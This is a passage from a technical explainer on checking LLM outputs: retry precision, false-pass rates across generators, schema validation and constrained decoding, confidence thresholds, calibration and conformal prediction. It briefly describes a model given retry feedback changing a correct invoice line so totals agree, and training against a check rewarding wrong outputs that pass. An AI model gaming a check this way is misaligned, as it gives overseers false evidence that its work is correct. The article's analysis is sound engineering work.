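In total 5,000 correct records and 1,000 wrong ones pass, a precision of 83%. The program retries the 4,000 that failed, but these are no longer an even mixture, because 3,800 of them are smudged. On the second try:

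- The 200 clear invoices give 190 correct records, which pass, and 10 wrong ones, of which 2 pass.
- The 3,800 smudged invoices give 190 correct records, which pass, and 3,610 wrong ones, of which 722 pass.

On the second try, 380 correct records and 724 wrong ones pass, a precision of 34%. On the third try, precision is about 22%. It falls because most of the easy tasks have already passed, leaving harder ones to retry, even though the generator and the check are as good as they were on the first try.

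If the company retries until every invoice passes, the success rate has a ceiling of 99% (0.95/0.96) for the clear invoices and 21% (0.05/0.24) for the smudged ones. Iyengar proves that overall success tends to the average of the ceilings for the individual tasks, which is 60% here. The first-try precision of 83% would be far too high an estimate of the overall ceiling.

Without retries, the company has 5,000 correct records, 1,000 wrong ones that passed, and 4,000 known failures. With unlimited retries, it has about 5,990 correct records, 4,010 wrong ones, and no known failures. The retries turned the 4,000 known failures into 990 correct records and 3,010 wrong ones that look exactly like the correct ones. A dashboard that reports pass rates would show an improvement from 60% to 100%.

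Real tasks do differ this much. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average, according to Iyengar. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would include a correct answer 96% of the time. The measured figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

Stroebl and colleagues saw the same split on HumanEval, where most problems were either easy or hard for a given model. For Llama 3.1 8B, they put 58% of the problems in an easy group, which the model solved 87% of the time, and 42% in a hard group, which it solved 13% of the time. The tests passed every correct program (t = 1) and a quarter of the wrong ones (f = 0.25). With these figures, the same calculation gives a precision of about 84% for programs that pass on the first try, 58% on the second and 42% on the third, so from the third try onwards a passing program is more likely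 to be wrong than right.

Ignoring the price of the model call, a try is worth making if the odds that a passing output is correct exceed the loss from a wrong output divided by the gain from a right one. In the invoice example, the odds are 5 on the first try and about 0.5 on the second. A company that loses four times as much from a wrong payment as it saves from an automatic correct one should accept first-try passes and send everything else to a clerk. If it loses ten times as much, it shouldn't rely on this check even for the first try.

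Stroebl and colleagues measured the best number of tries on HumanEval by drawing 200 programs per problem and replaying them in random orders. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even with no penalty for computation. Past the best limit, net benefit fell much more slowly for some models than for others, and they found no intuitive reason for the difference.

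When tasks differ in difficulty and t > f, a program with a fixed number of tries does better to give every task one try before giving any task a second. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) prove in *More Bang for the Buck* that, under these conditions, each further try at the same task is less likely than the last to produce a correct output that passes. Working in rounds brings correct outputs sooner but does not raise the share of tasks eventually solved. In simulations with the GSM8K benchmark of school maths problems, a small Llama model eventually solved 99.0% of problems under a perfect check and 90.3% under one with t = 0.95 and f = 0.25. The 90.3% was the same whether the program went through the problems in rounds or kept trying each one until an output passed.

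These results assume that tries at the same task are independent. Iyengar does not model near-duplicate answers, and a generator that misreads a smudge once may well misread it the same way again. Retries that give the model a message about what failed, as `Refine` does in DSPy, don't fit the formula either. The message may help the model find its mistake, but it also reveals what the check requires. If the message is that the total disagrees with the lines, the model can make them agree by changing a correct line. Training a model against a check creates a similar selection pressure, since it rewards whatever passes, including wrong outputs that the check misses.

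### Better generators and the same check

Because f is an average over the errors that a particular generator makes, it can change when the company switches generators, even if the check stays the same.

Suppose a generator gets 900 of 1,000 records right and makes each of the five Harlow Paper errors 20 times. The check on tax and totals from the first section rejects the 20 totals returned as text and the 20 that don't add up. It passes the 60 records with swapped dates, missing lines or wrong suppliers, so f is 60/100, or 0.6. The company then buys a better generator, which never gets a total wrong or returns one as text, but makes the other three errors as often as before. Of 1,000 records, 940 are now right and all 60 wrong ones pass, so f rises to 1 even though the check hasn't changed.

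Iyengar measured this effect for 17 models on HumanEval, again using the original tests as the check and the extended ones as the truth. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. More accurate models generally had a higher f, with a rank correlation of 0.97. On MBPP, another set of simple programming tasks, the correlation was 0.95 across ten models. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to current models, but they show how much f can vary between models on the same tests.

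Wrong programs that pass tend to be nearly right. In one example from Stroebl and colleagues, a program meant to return the positive numbers in a list also converted each number to a whole number. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Another program, meant to sort number words, dropped any repeats, an error the permutation test in the previous section is designed to catch. A program that crashes or returns nonsense would fail almost any test, and better models write fewer of those. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found a similar pattern when a language model did the checking. Stronger generators made fewer surface errors, such as self-contradictions, and the checker rejected a smaller share of their wrong answers.

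Passing outputs need not get worse as generators improve, because a better generator also raises p. In the invoice example, precision was 900/960, or 93.75%, with the old generator and is 94% with the new one. The new generator has removed exactly the errors that the check was catching, so the check now adds nothing, and the company still pays the same 60 wrong records per 1,000 invoices.

Precision falls only if f rises enough to outweigh the gain in p. If p goes from 0.80 to 0.90 and t stays the same, a check that starts with f = 0.30 loses precision only if f rises above 0.675.

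This also explains how two findings that seem to conflict can both be true. Stroebl and colleagues report that weaker models have the higher "false positive rate", while Iyengar, who presents the HumanEval result as a replication of theirs, reports that stronger models do. Stroebl and colleagues use the term for the share of passing programs that are wrong, which is one minus the precision, while Iyengar uses it for f, the share of wrong programs that pass. For example, with t = 1, a model that is right 10% of the time with f = 0.015 has a precision of 88%, and a model that is right 85% of the time with f = 0.31 has a precision of 95%. The accuracies are invented for illustration, but the values of f are those measured for Vicuna-7B and GPT-4o.

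For checks that give a score, setting a separate passing score for each generator is a partial remedy. Iyengar compared how 19 reward models, which are models trained to score answers, scored maths answers from a larger and a smaller version of Llama 3.1. With a fixed passing score, 16 of the 19 passed the larger version's wrong answers more often than the smaller version's, because the larger version's answers generally scored higher, right or wrong. When the passing score was set separately for each version so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 passed the larger version's wrong answers more often, which is what chance would give. Unit tests and other yes-or-no checks have no passing score to adjust. Iyengar advises remeasuring the error rates of both kinds of check whenever the generator changes.

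### What false rejects cost

Making a check stricter usually lowers f, but it also tends to lower t. If the program has only one try, the chance that it ends with a correct output is tp, which can't be more than p because a check can't create a correct output. The check can stop wrong outputs from going further, but every false reject loses a correct one.

Iyengar shows how large the loss can be on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI agents fix real faults in open-source software. One agent resolved 32.5% of the issues on a single attempt. When a model estimated the probability that each patch was correct and rejected those below 0.5, the agent resolved 25.1%. The filter had rejected about 23% of the correct patches, and the agent had no second attempt to replace them.

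That comparison treats a wrong patch and no patch as equally bad. If wrong patches do harm, the filter may still be worth having. For the check with t = 0.95 and f = 0.30 and a generator with p = 0.80, filtering 1,000 single tries loses 40 correct outputs and blocks 140 wrong ones. Filtering is worthwhile if the harm from a wrong output is more than about 0.29 times the value of a correct one. This is almost certainly true for invoices, because a clerk can still process a correct record that the check rejected, so the company loses only the clerk's time.

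A strict check does less harm when more attempts are allowed, because a later attempt can replace a correct output that the check rejected. In the SWE-bench experiment, the best plan found from a labelled sample used no filter for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more. A fixed threshold of 0.5 was 2.6 percentage points worse on average than the best choice for each number of attempts.

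Retrying doesn't help much if the check rejects the same kind of correct output every time. Brown and colleagues ran the tests for 122 programming-contest problems on solutions known to be correct, and for 35 of the problems at least one of these solutions failed. Some problems allowed several valid answers, but the tests accepted only one. Other tests used inputs that the problem statement had ruled out, such as zero where the number had to be positive. To pass, a generator has to solve the problem and also happen to give the answer that the tests accept.

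## Checks of form: valid structure with wrong content

Deployed programs check the form of an output more often than its meaning, usually by comparing it with a schema. A schema is a formal description of the fields and types that a structured output must have. Most programs ask the model for JSON, a text format for named fields and lists, and write the schema in a companion language called JSON Schema. A schema for the invoice record might look like this:

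```
{"type": "object",
 "required": ["supplier", "date", "due", "lines", "tax", "total"],
 "properties": {
   "supplier": {"type": "string"},
   "date":  {"type": "string", "pattern": "^\\d{4}-\\d{2}-\\d{2}$"},
   "due":   {"type": "string", "pattern": "^\\d{4}-\\d{2}-\\d{2}$"},
   "lines": {"type": "array", "items": {"type": "number"}},
   "tax":   {"type": "number"},
   "total": {"type": "number"}}}
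```

### Rejecting a malformed reply and preventing one

A validator parses the finished reply, a step that fails if a bracket is missing, and then tests the record against each rule. Passing guarantees only that the reply has all six fields, with dates in the right pattern and numbers where the schema requires them. Of the five misreadings of the Harlow Paper invoice, this schema catches only the total given as text. The other four pass because the wrong total of 102.00 is a number, the swapped dates are still dates, a list of two lines is as valid as a list of three, and the misread name "Harlow Print" is a string.

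Constrained decoding enforces the schema earlier, while the model is writing. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the probabilities of the possible tokens. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, a 2026 paper on this method, describes how the decoder sets the probability of every token that would break the schema to zero and scales up the rest so that they sum to 1.

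Suppose that after `"total":` the model gives probability 0.6 to a quotation mark, 0.3 to the correct total, 120.00, and 0.1 to a wrong one, 102.00, treating each number as one token for simplicity. The schema rules out the quotation mark, so the mask leaves 0.75 for 120.00 and 0.25 for 102.00. The mask prevents the model from writing the total as text, but still allows the wrong number. It may even make the figure less reliable. If the quotation mark would always have led to "120.00", the model would have written the correct figure 90% of the time without the mask, compared with 75% with it.

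Constrained decoding guarantees that a reply satisfies the rules the decoder enforces, provided the reply is complete. A length limit can cut the reply off halfway, and providers enforce only part of JSON Schema. Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, had six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic extract data from 35 PDF documents, first with the schema in the prompt and then with each provider's constrained mode. The share of valid outputs fell from 51% to 37%. Every provider rejected the schema for résumés, which eliminated 26 valid outputs, and the net loss across all documents was 30.

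A validator filters outputs, whereas constrained decoding changes how the model generates them. If the constraint works, a later schema check passes every output, right or wrong, so t and f are both 1 and a pass doesn't change the odds that the output is correct. The program also loses malformed output as a warning sign. In *Validation and Simulation Catch Different Errors* (2026), a study of machine-written circuits, a model once answered in conversational Spanish instead of JSON. A validator would reject that reply. Constrained decoding would have forced the model to produce a well-formed circuit, which might not have been the one the user wanted.

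The earlier generator gets 900 of 1,000 invoices right and makes each of the five errors 20 times. With a validator, 980 records pass and 900 of them are correct. With constrained decoding, if the mask turns every text total into the right number and changes nothing else, all 1,000 pass and 920 are correct. Either way, 80 wrong records go through to payment.

### How often valid outputs are wrong

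*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula et al., 2026) tested 21 models on extracting data from text, scanned pages and meetings, with the scans and meetings given as transcripts. On the 5,000 text records, 16 of the models complied with the schema more than 97% of the time, yet each got 17% to 25% of values wrong. (The paper reports a range of 17% to 31%, but the 31% is for GPT-OSS-20B, which complied only 85.8% of the time and scored zero when it didn't.) The best model on each kind of source got 83.0% of values right on text, 67.2% on scans and 23.7% on meetings.

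These figures somewhat overstate the errors, because the benchmark requires an exact match. "United States" counts as wrong where the reference answer has "American", and so does a correct explanation in different words. Other errors are real, as when one model gave a product's target age as "25 to 35" but the meeting transcript supported 15 to 35.

*ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues, 2026) is a dataset of extractions from web pages. For a training subset, Brach and colleagues had GPT-5-nano write the target outputs and discarded any that failed the schema, so compliance was 100%. Three of the researchers then compared 100 examples with the original pages and edited 77, changing 272 of 858 values (31.7%), adding 23 and removing 44. They may have missed other errors because they worked from the model's drafts. A small model trained on the uncorrected outputs learns to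 imitate their errors too.

The gap between validity and correctness depends heavily on the task. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini with six Python implementations on five business tasks, for a total of 5,400 runs, and scored validity separately from correctness. It flagged any output with a task score below 0.99, so a single wrong field could get an output flagged.

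| Task | Valid outputs | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering policy questions | 609 | 370 | 61% |
| Extracting records | 1,194 | 642 | 54% |
| Routing support requests | 551 | 175 | 32% |
| Writing database queries | 600 | 94 | 16% |
| Summarising reports | 737 | 9 | 1% |

The flags are candidates for human review, not confirmed errors, and the low figure for summaries may partly reflect a more forgiving scorer.

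Three of the implementations produced valid outputs nearly 100% of the time, and the other three only 33% to 39%. The first three had average task scores of 0.91 to 0.94, and the others 0.31 to 0.37. If invalid outputs score zero, dividing each average by the share of valid outputs gives the average score of the valid outputs, which is between 0.91 and 0.95 for all six. The higher-scoring implementations therefore produced valid outputs more often, but those outputs were about as good as the valid outputs from the other three. These results don't establish a ranking of the libraries, because one of the weak implementations reached 100% validity in a smaller follow-up.

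### A half-hour meeting that lasts three hours

In a tool call, the model names a function and supplies its arguments, and software then runs the function, so a wrong value leads to a wrong action. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on scheduling meetings. Each request stated the duration, attendee, topic, date and start time, which the model had to return as arguments to `create_calendar_event`. Ray ran 200 requests with the prompt asking for JSON and 200 with the schema enforced during decoding, then compared the returned arguments with the request.

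| | JSON requested in the prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 200 | 200 |
| Correct | 183 (91.5%) | 96 (48.0%) |
| Only the duration wrong | 8 | 102 |
| Only the topic wrong | 7 | 0 |
| Several fields wrong | 2 | 2 |

In one case the request was for a 30-minute meeting with Leo. The constrained output had the right date, time, attendee and topic, but gave the duration as 180 minutes. The schema required only a whole number of at least 1, so it accepted 180, and a calendar would have booked three hours. All 104 failures under the enforced schema included a wrong duration. The results do not show why the constraint caused errors in that field.

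Ray's main experiment tested three small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and SmolLM2-1.7B, each on 1,000 short problems such as two-step arithmetic and tracking who holds a key. Enforcing the schema raised validity from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of right answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. Many of the right answers without enforcement were in malformed replies, so the loss was smaller for software that needs valid JSON, where the share of right and usable answers fell from 12.0% to 11.0%. But valid wrong answers rose from 49.5% to 88.9% of all outputs, and the share of valid outputs that were right fell from about 20% to 11%.

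SmolLM2 was the counterexample because its unconstrained JSON was so poor that the constraint helped. Ray's figures imply that its share of usable correct answers rose from about 3% to 18.7%. Its share of valid but wrong answers also rose, by 37 percentage points, because most of the newly valid outputs were wrong.

Other studies find smaller losses or none. *The Format Tax* (2026) attributes most of the accuracy loss to asking for a format in the prompt and little to enforcing it. When Singh and colleagues enforced the schema for three large commercial models on the meeting transcripts, value accuracy changed by −0.7 to +3.3 points. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five small models on 14 tasks and found that constraints raised content accuracy for four of them, in one case from 0.77 to 0.99, while the fifth was already perfect.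 Two of the models had written prices as text, and the constraint corrected this by turning "4.98" into the number 4.98.

The difference seems to depend on the original error. A mask can fix the format of an answer that is otherwise right, but it can't supply a step the model left out. One of Chavan's tasks needed two tool calls, a web search and an email. The smallest model made only the search, with or without the constraint, and the schema allowed that because it required at least one call. Another model made both calls under the constraint, but the email it wrote read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." It still got full marks because the scorer checked only whether the arguments were present.

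Ray recommends letting the model solve the problem in free text, then converting the answer to the required form. In a small comparison across four models, this produced correct answers 40.7% of the time, compared with 26.8% when the schema applied from the start. Any mistakes in the free-text answer remain after conversion.

Wrong arguments matter most when the tool accepts them. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) reports that one schema-valid wrong argument raised the rate of wrong final results by 22.0 percentage points overall and by 44.7 points when the corrupted call ran without an error. An error message presumably gives the agent a chance to notice the problem.

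### Why form is still worth checking

A schema check needs no second model or known answer, and preventing invalid structure during generation can also add little overhead. In Chavan's tests, the XGrammar decoder took 4 to 8 milliseconds to prepare a schema and slowed four of the five models by less than 4%.

The check also raises no false alarms about the errors it covers. If the payment software needs a number, a text total is wrong. Without the check, the program may crash or, worse, continue with a wrong value. In JavaScript, adding a fee of 5 to the text "120.00" gives "120.005", which looks like a number and can pass through many later steps before anyone notices.

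Checks of content usually depend on checks of form. A program can't compare an invoice's total with its line items until the amounts are numbers, or check whether the due date falls before the invoice date until it can read both dates.

Failures of form are also often easy to repair. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) checked replies with the Python library Pydantic and sent any error message back to the model, which could try up to three more times. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on all 475 of its first attempts because it wrapped its JSON in code-block markers. With retries, 451 of the 475 passed validation, though Verma did not test whether their content was right.

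A form check can make false rejects when its rules are stricter than the task requires. One of Verma's schemas required identifiers to begin with a letter, so it rejected `888_7th_avenue`, a faithful identifier for an entity named after its street address. Limits on text length caused 18 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 28 failures. For example, answers of 417 to 500 characters exceeded a cap of 400. When Verma raised the caps and revalidated the same stored outputs, all 18 passed. They were false rejects only if nothing downstream needed the shorter text.

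### When a schema begins to test content

A schema tests content when its rules exclude wrong values of the right type. JSON Schema can limit a field to a list of allowed values (an enumeration) or to a range. A list of approved suppliers would reject the misspelling "Harlow Papper" but accept Harlow Print if that company is also approved. A maximum of 120 minutes would have caught Leo's three-hour meeting, but it would also reject a three-hour meeting that someone did request, and accept a 60-minute booking when the request was for 30.

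JSON Schema cannot compare one field with another, as Verma notes, but Pydantic lets developers add such checks in code. Requiring the due date to be no earlier than the invoice date catches the swapped dates, and requiring the total to equal the lines plus tax catches the 102.00. With the text total, three of the five errors are now caught. The record with the missing line still passes because its tax and total match the two remaining lines (75.50 + 15.10 = 90.60). The wrong supplier also passes because nothing else in the record contradicts it.

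Some rules require an identifier to exist. *Cross-Dialect Generalization Without Retraining* (2026) describes a decoder for MLIR, a language used inside compilers, that lets the model refer only to names the program has already defined. The paper proves that no finished output refers to an undefined name, but an output can still use a defined name where a different one is correct.

Putting such a list in the decoder has a different effect from putting it in a validator. Suppose Harlow Paper is a new supplier and not yet on the approved list. A validator rejects the correct reading of the page, and a clerk then adds the supplier to the list. A decoder restricted to the list can't write "Harlow Paper" and may well write "Harlow Print", which passes because it is on the list.

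Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, measured a related effect with three small Qwen3 models, in English and Korean. Each model had to choose one of ten tools or answer "None", and for half of the requests none of the tools was suitable. Restricting the decoder to the ten names and "None" made the models better at choosing a tool when one was needed. But compared with free generation, it reduced correct "None" answers in four of the six model-language combinations, by up to 29.5 percentage points, and did not clearly increase them in the other two. Adding "unknown" to a list of suppliers is therefore not enough, since the generator may not choose it when it should.

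A program can also write a schema for a single request. If the purchase order names Harlow Paper, the schema can require exactly that supplier, and a validator will reject an output that names Harlow Print. If the decoder enforces the same rule, it will write "Harlow Paper" whatever name is on the page, so the field will no longer be evidence of who sent the invoice.

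## Confidence thresholds and correctness

A schema check can't catch a record that confuses Harlow Paper with Harlow Print when both are approved suppliers. Many developers therefore also get a score for the model's confidence in each record, and accept only records that score above a threshold such as 0.9.

Confidence is a *proxy* for correctness, a measurable quantity that correlates with correctness but does not guarantee it. The sharpness of a scan is another proxy. Suppose a generator reads 97% of sharp scans correctly and 80% of blurred ones. Accepting only sharp scans would lower the error rate, but it would still accept the 3% of sharp scans that are misread and reject the 80% of blurred scans that are read correctly. Passing a threshold on a proxy is usually neither necessary nor sufficient for correctness, so the result does not prove whether a particular record is correct.

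A proxy can also stop working when circumstances change. If the company buys a better scanner, every scan is sharp and every record passes, including those with errors unrelated to blur. The rule that a total equals the line items plus tax doesn't depend on the scanner.

### What the signals measure

The first signal is token probability. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer y gives the probability of the whole answer to the prompt x:

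$$c(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A string's probability measures how likely the model was to write those exact words. Different strings can express the same answer (Hu, Zhang et al., 2026, *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*). If the model gives 0.5 to "2 April" and 0.4 to "April 2", it has put 90% of its probability on one date, but neither string scores above 0.5. For open-ended answers, *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) avoids this problem by asking the model whether its answer is correct. The score is P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)), where P(Yes) and P(No) are the probabilities that the next token is "Yes" or "No".

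A program can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, which works even when the provider hides the token probabilities. The model generates this percentage as text, as it does the rest of its output. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns how people express confidence, but not how often people who express it that way are right.

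*Semantic entropy* is the spread of meanings across repeated answers. The program asks the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning, and takes the share p_c of answers in each group:

$$SE = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c$$

If a model reads a supplier's name ten times and its answers split evenly between Harlow Paper and Harlow Print, the entropy is 0.69. If all ten answers are Harlow Print, the entropy is 0, the lowest possible value, even if Harlow Paper sent the invoice. Ten replies of "I don't know" also give 0.

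The last signal comes from a *probe*, a small classifier that takes as input the model's activations (the numbers the model computes while processing text). Developers train the probe on answers already marked right or wrong, and it then estimates the chance that a new answer is right.

A threshold on any of these signals, such as "confidence is at least 0.9", is a predicate on the model's behaviour, not on the truth of its answer. Suppose a smudge makes an invoice from Harlow Paper and one from Harlow Print look identical when scanned. The model receives the same input both times, so its token probabilities, activations and distribution of answers are the same. The answer "Harlow Print" is right for only one of the invoices, but no threshold on these signals can distinguish the two cases. The probe used correct answers during training, but it has none for the new invoice.

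### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the observed share of correct answers. A calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. *Discrimination* is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Its usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one.

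*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for filtering. A model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for filtering. Any threshold accepts either all of its answers or none, and its AUROC is 0.5. Another model that is also right 70% of the time, but assigns 99% confidence to its right answers and 98% to its wrong ones, is badly calibrated, yet a threshold of 98.5% separates right from wrong perfectly.

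Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor separation of correct and incorrect answers. With labelled examples, a developer can find that answers a model scores at 99% are correct about 80% of the time, and adjust the scores to match. But an adjustment that keeps the scores in the same order leaves AUROC unchanged, so it can't help the model that assigns 70% to every answer.

Real models' confidence scores often rank answers well but misstate how likely they are to be correct. Xie and colleagues tested five open models on seven tasks and found average AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.81, well above chance, but average gaps between confidence and accuracy of 11 to 26 percentage points. They attribute much of the gap to reinforcement learning, in which an answer that earns only slightly more reward than the alternatives gains probability with each update and can end up with a probability near 1. When they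 trained Qwen3-4B further on worked examples, including its own correct solutions, the gap fell from 16.3 points to 3.4 and AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.88.

Even perfect calibration only matches confidence to average accuracy. If a calibrated model accepts 1,000 answers, each at 95% confidence, about 50 will be wrong. The scores don't distinguish these from the correct answers, because all 1,000 are the same. Raising the threshold to 96% would reject every answer, including the roughly 950 correct ones.

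An acceptable average error rate can also hide a high error rate in one group. Suppose 900 of the accepted records come from familiar suppliers and contain 9 errors, while 100 come from new suppliers and contain 41. The overall error rate is 5%, as guaranteed, but 41% of the new suppliers' records are wrong. The chance that a record contains an error also rises with its number of fields. If an invoice has six fields, each right 95% of the time and independent of the others, all six are right only 74% of the time.

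### Choosing a threshold

*Selective prediction* means answering some inputs and abstaining on the rest, usually by comparing a confidence score with a threshold. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who in 1970 derived rules for weighing the harm of an error against the harm of abstaining. *Coverage* is the share of inputs that the system answers, and *selective risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong, which equals one minus the precision of a pass.

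Suppose a company marks 1,000 invoice records as right or wrong and tries several thresholds:

| Threshold | Coverage | Wrong records accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 40% | 4 | 1.0% |
| 0.95 | 65% | 20 | 3.1% |
| 0.90 | 80% | 48 | 6.0% |
| None | 100% | 120 | 12.0% |

Plotting risk against coverage gives the *risk-coverage curve*. If confidence separates right outputs from wrong ones well, risk falls steeply as coverage falls. A flat curve means that abstaining doesn't reduce risk. A company that can tolerate 5% errors would choose the 0.95 threshold from this table. A clerk would then handle 350 records, 100 of them wrong and 250 right.

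The company should choose the threshold on labelled records that it did not use to build the score, and then measure the error on a separate labelled set. Someone who tries many thresholds and keeps the lowest that meets the target will sometimes pick one that met it by luck. In *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records with a Fine-Tuned Vision-Language Model* (2026), the lowest threshold to reach 99% accuracy on the validation pages reached 98.7% on the test pages. That shortfall is small enough to be chance, but a company that had promised 99% would still have missed its target.

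### Wrong answers with almost no entropy

In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested how well such thresholds meet their targets. They used four small open models (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 8B) and 1,000 questions from each of three sets: TriviaQA for general knowledge, BioASQ for biomedicine and MedicalQA for medicine. Each model answered each question once with little randomness, and an LLM judge marked that answer right or wrong. The model also gave ten answers with more randomness, which were used to measure semantic entropy. The researchers used 70% of the questions to train the probes, 15% to set the thresholds and 15% to test them.

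Phillips and colleagues compared three entropy-based scores: the average improbability of the answer's tokens, semantic entropy, and a probe trained to predict semantic entropy without sampling extra answers. They then combined each score with a second probe, trained to predict whether the model will answer correctly. This correctness probe reads the activations just before the model begins to answer, so it doesn't use the answer itself.

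On TriviaQA, many of Qwen's answers, both right and wrong, had semantic entropy near zero. A threshold can't separate answers with the same score, so there is a floor on the error rate among accepted answers. If 400 answers have zero entropy and 60 of them are wrong, even the strictest threshold that accepts any answers will have a 15% error rate. Phillips and colleagues found such a floor for Ministral on BioASQ, where the entropy scores couldn't bring the error down to 15% without rejecting nearly every answer. When they set thresholds for strict error targets, the actual error stayed well above the targets.

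Adding the correctness probe lowered the error floor. The table gives the average distance between target and realised error for Ministral on BioASQ, over targets from 5% to 30%.

| Score | Alone | With the correctness probe |
|---|---|---|
| Token improbability | 18.7 points | 7.0 points |
| Semantic entropy | 7.1 points | 6.1 points |
| Probe for semantic entropy | 10.0 points | 6.9 points |

Phillips and colleagues conclude that adding the probe to another score generally helps, with semantic entropy on MedicalQA as the clearest exception. Their results for individual models are more mixed. Adding the probe to token improbability raised AUROC in 10 of the 12 pairings of model and question set, but adding it to semantic entropy, usually the best single score, raised AUROC in only 5. Adding it to semantic entropy also brought the realised error closer to the target in only 5. With 150 test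 questions per pairing, some of these differences may be noise. On MedicalQA, the models were right only 17% to 23% of the time, and even the best combination of model and score missed its targets by an average of 20 points.

The probe seems to detect something that entropy misses. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions that models tend to repeat confidently, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy and 0.77 to 0.92 for probes. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, when every sampled answer had the same meaning, the answer was wrong in nearly half of cases.

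### Overconfidence in a model's own responses

Asking a model to judge its own answer introduces another bias. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open models multiple-choice questions, each with one of the four options as a proposed answer, and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. The proposed answer appeared in the model's own turn of the conversation in one version and in the user's message in the other.

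The models were more confident in an answer when it appeared to be their own than when it appeared to be the user's. The average difference was 15.8 percentage points when confidence was measured by the probability of the token "true", 18.1 when the models stated a percentage, and 26.8 when they used a scale from "very low" to "very high". GPT-5.2, a commercial model, showed the same bias, with differences of 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points. Only one option can be right, so the confidences for the four options should add up to 100%, but they added up to between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and to between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's.

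Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it. This adds almost no overhead and reduced the average calibration error under all three methods, though the totals above show that much overconfidence remains. It may not improve filtering much, because if confidence in right and wrong answers falls by the same amount, their ranking doesn't change.

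### Confidence in frontier models

Newer and larger models are sometimes much better calibrated, but not reliably so. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 commercial models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and computed their Brier scores, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome. An answer given at 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access (0.105). Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence.

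A model that scores well on one test may not score well on another. Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, gave 20 models 524 questions and asked whether they would keep or withdraw each answer, and whether they would bet on it. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96.6% of its answers, and 94.3% of those were right, compared with 94.4% of the ones it withdrew. These yes-or-no choices give a very accurate model little room to show doubt, which may explain part of the difference from ConfidenceBench. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest AUROC, 0.717. Its accuracy was 92.7% on all the questions and 98.7% on the 30% where it was most confident.

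DeepSeek-R1's signal was inversely related to correctness. The answers it kept were right 25.3% of the time, and those it withdrew were right 98.6% of the time. A program that reversed the rule would have filtered very well, but nobody could have known to reverse it without labelled answers.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested models on a task closer to office work, in which they answered 41 questions, three times each, from a folder of financial documents. When the folder held only relevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90% confidence for all 123 answers, and 17% were wrong, so a 90% threshold would have removed none of the errors. Fable 5 was right on 89.4% of all its answers and on 94.8% of the 97 to which it gave at least 90% confidence. The same threshold would have removed 8 of its 13 wrong answers, along with 18 right ones. The automatic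 grader marked some right answers wrong because of their wording, so these figures probably overstate the errors.

### What a conformal guarantee covers

*Conformal* methods choose a threshold with a mathematical guarantee that holds even if the model is badly calibrated. The basic version, split conformal prediction, returns a set of possible answers:

1. Take n labelled cases and compute, for each, a score that is low when the correct answer fits the model's output well.
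2. Choose a tolerated miss rate α, and let q be the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
3. For a new case, return every answer whose score is at most q.

If Y is the correct answer for the new case and S is the returned set, then

$$P(Y \in S) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

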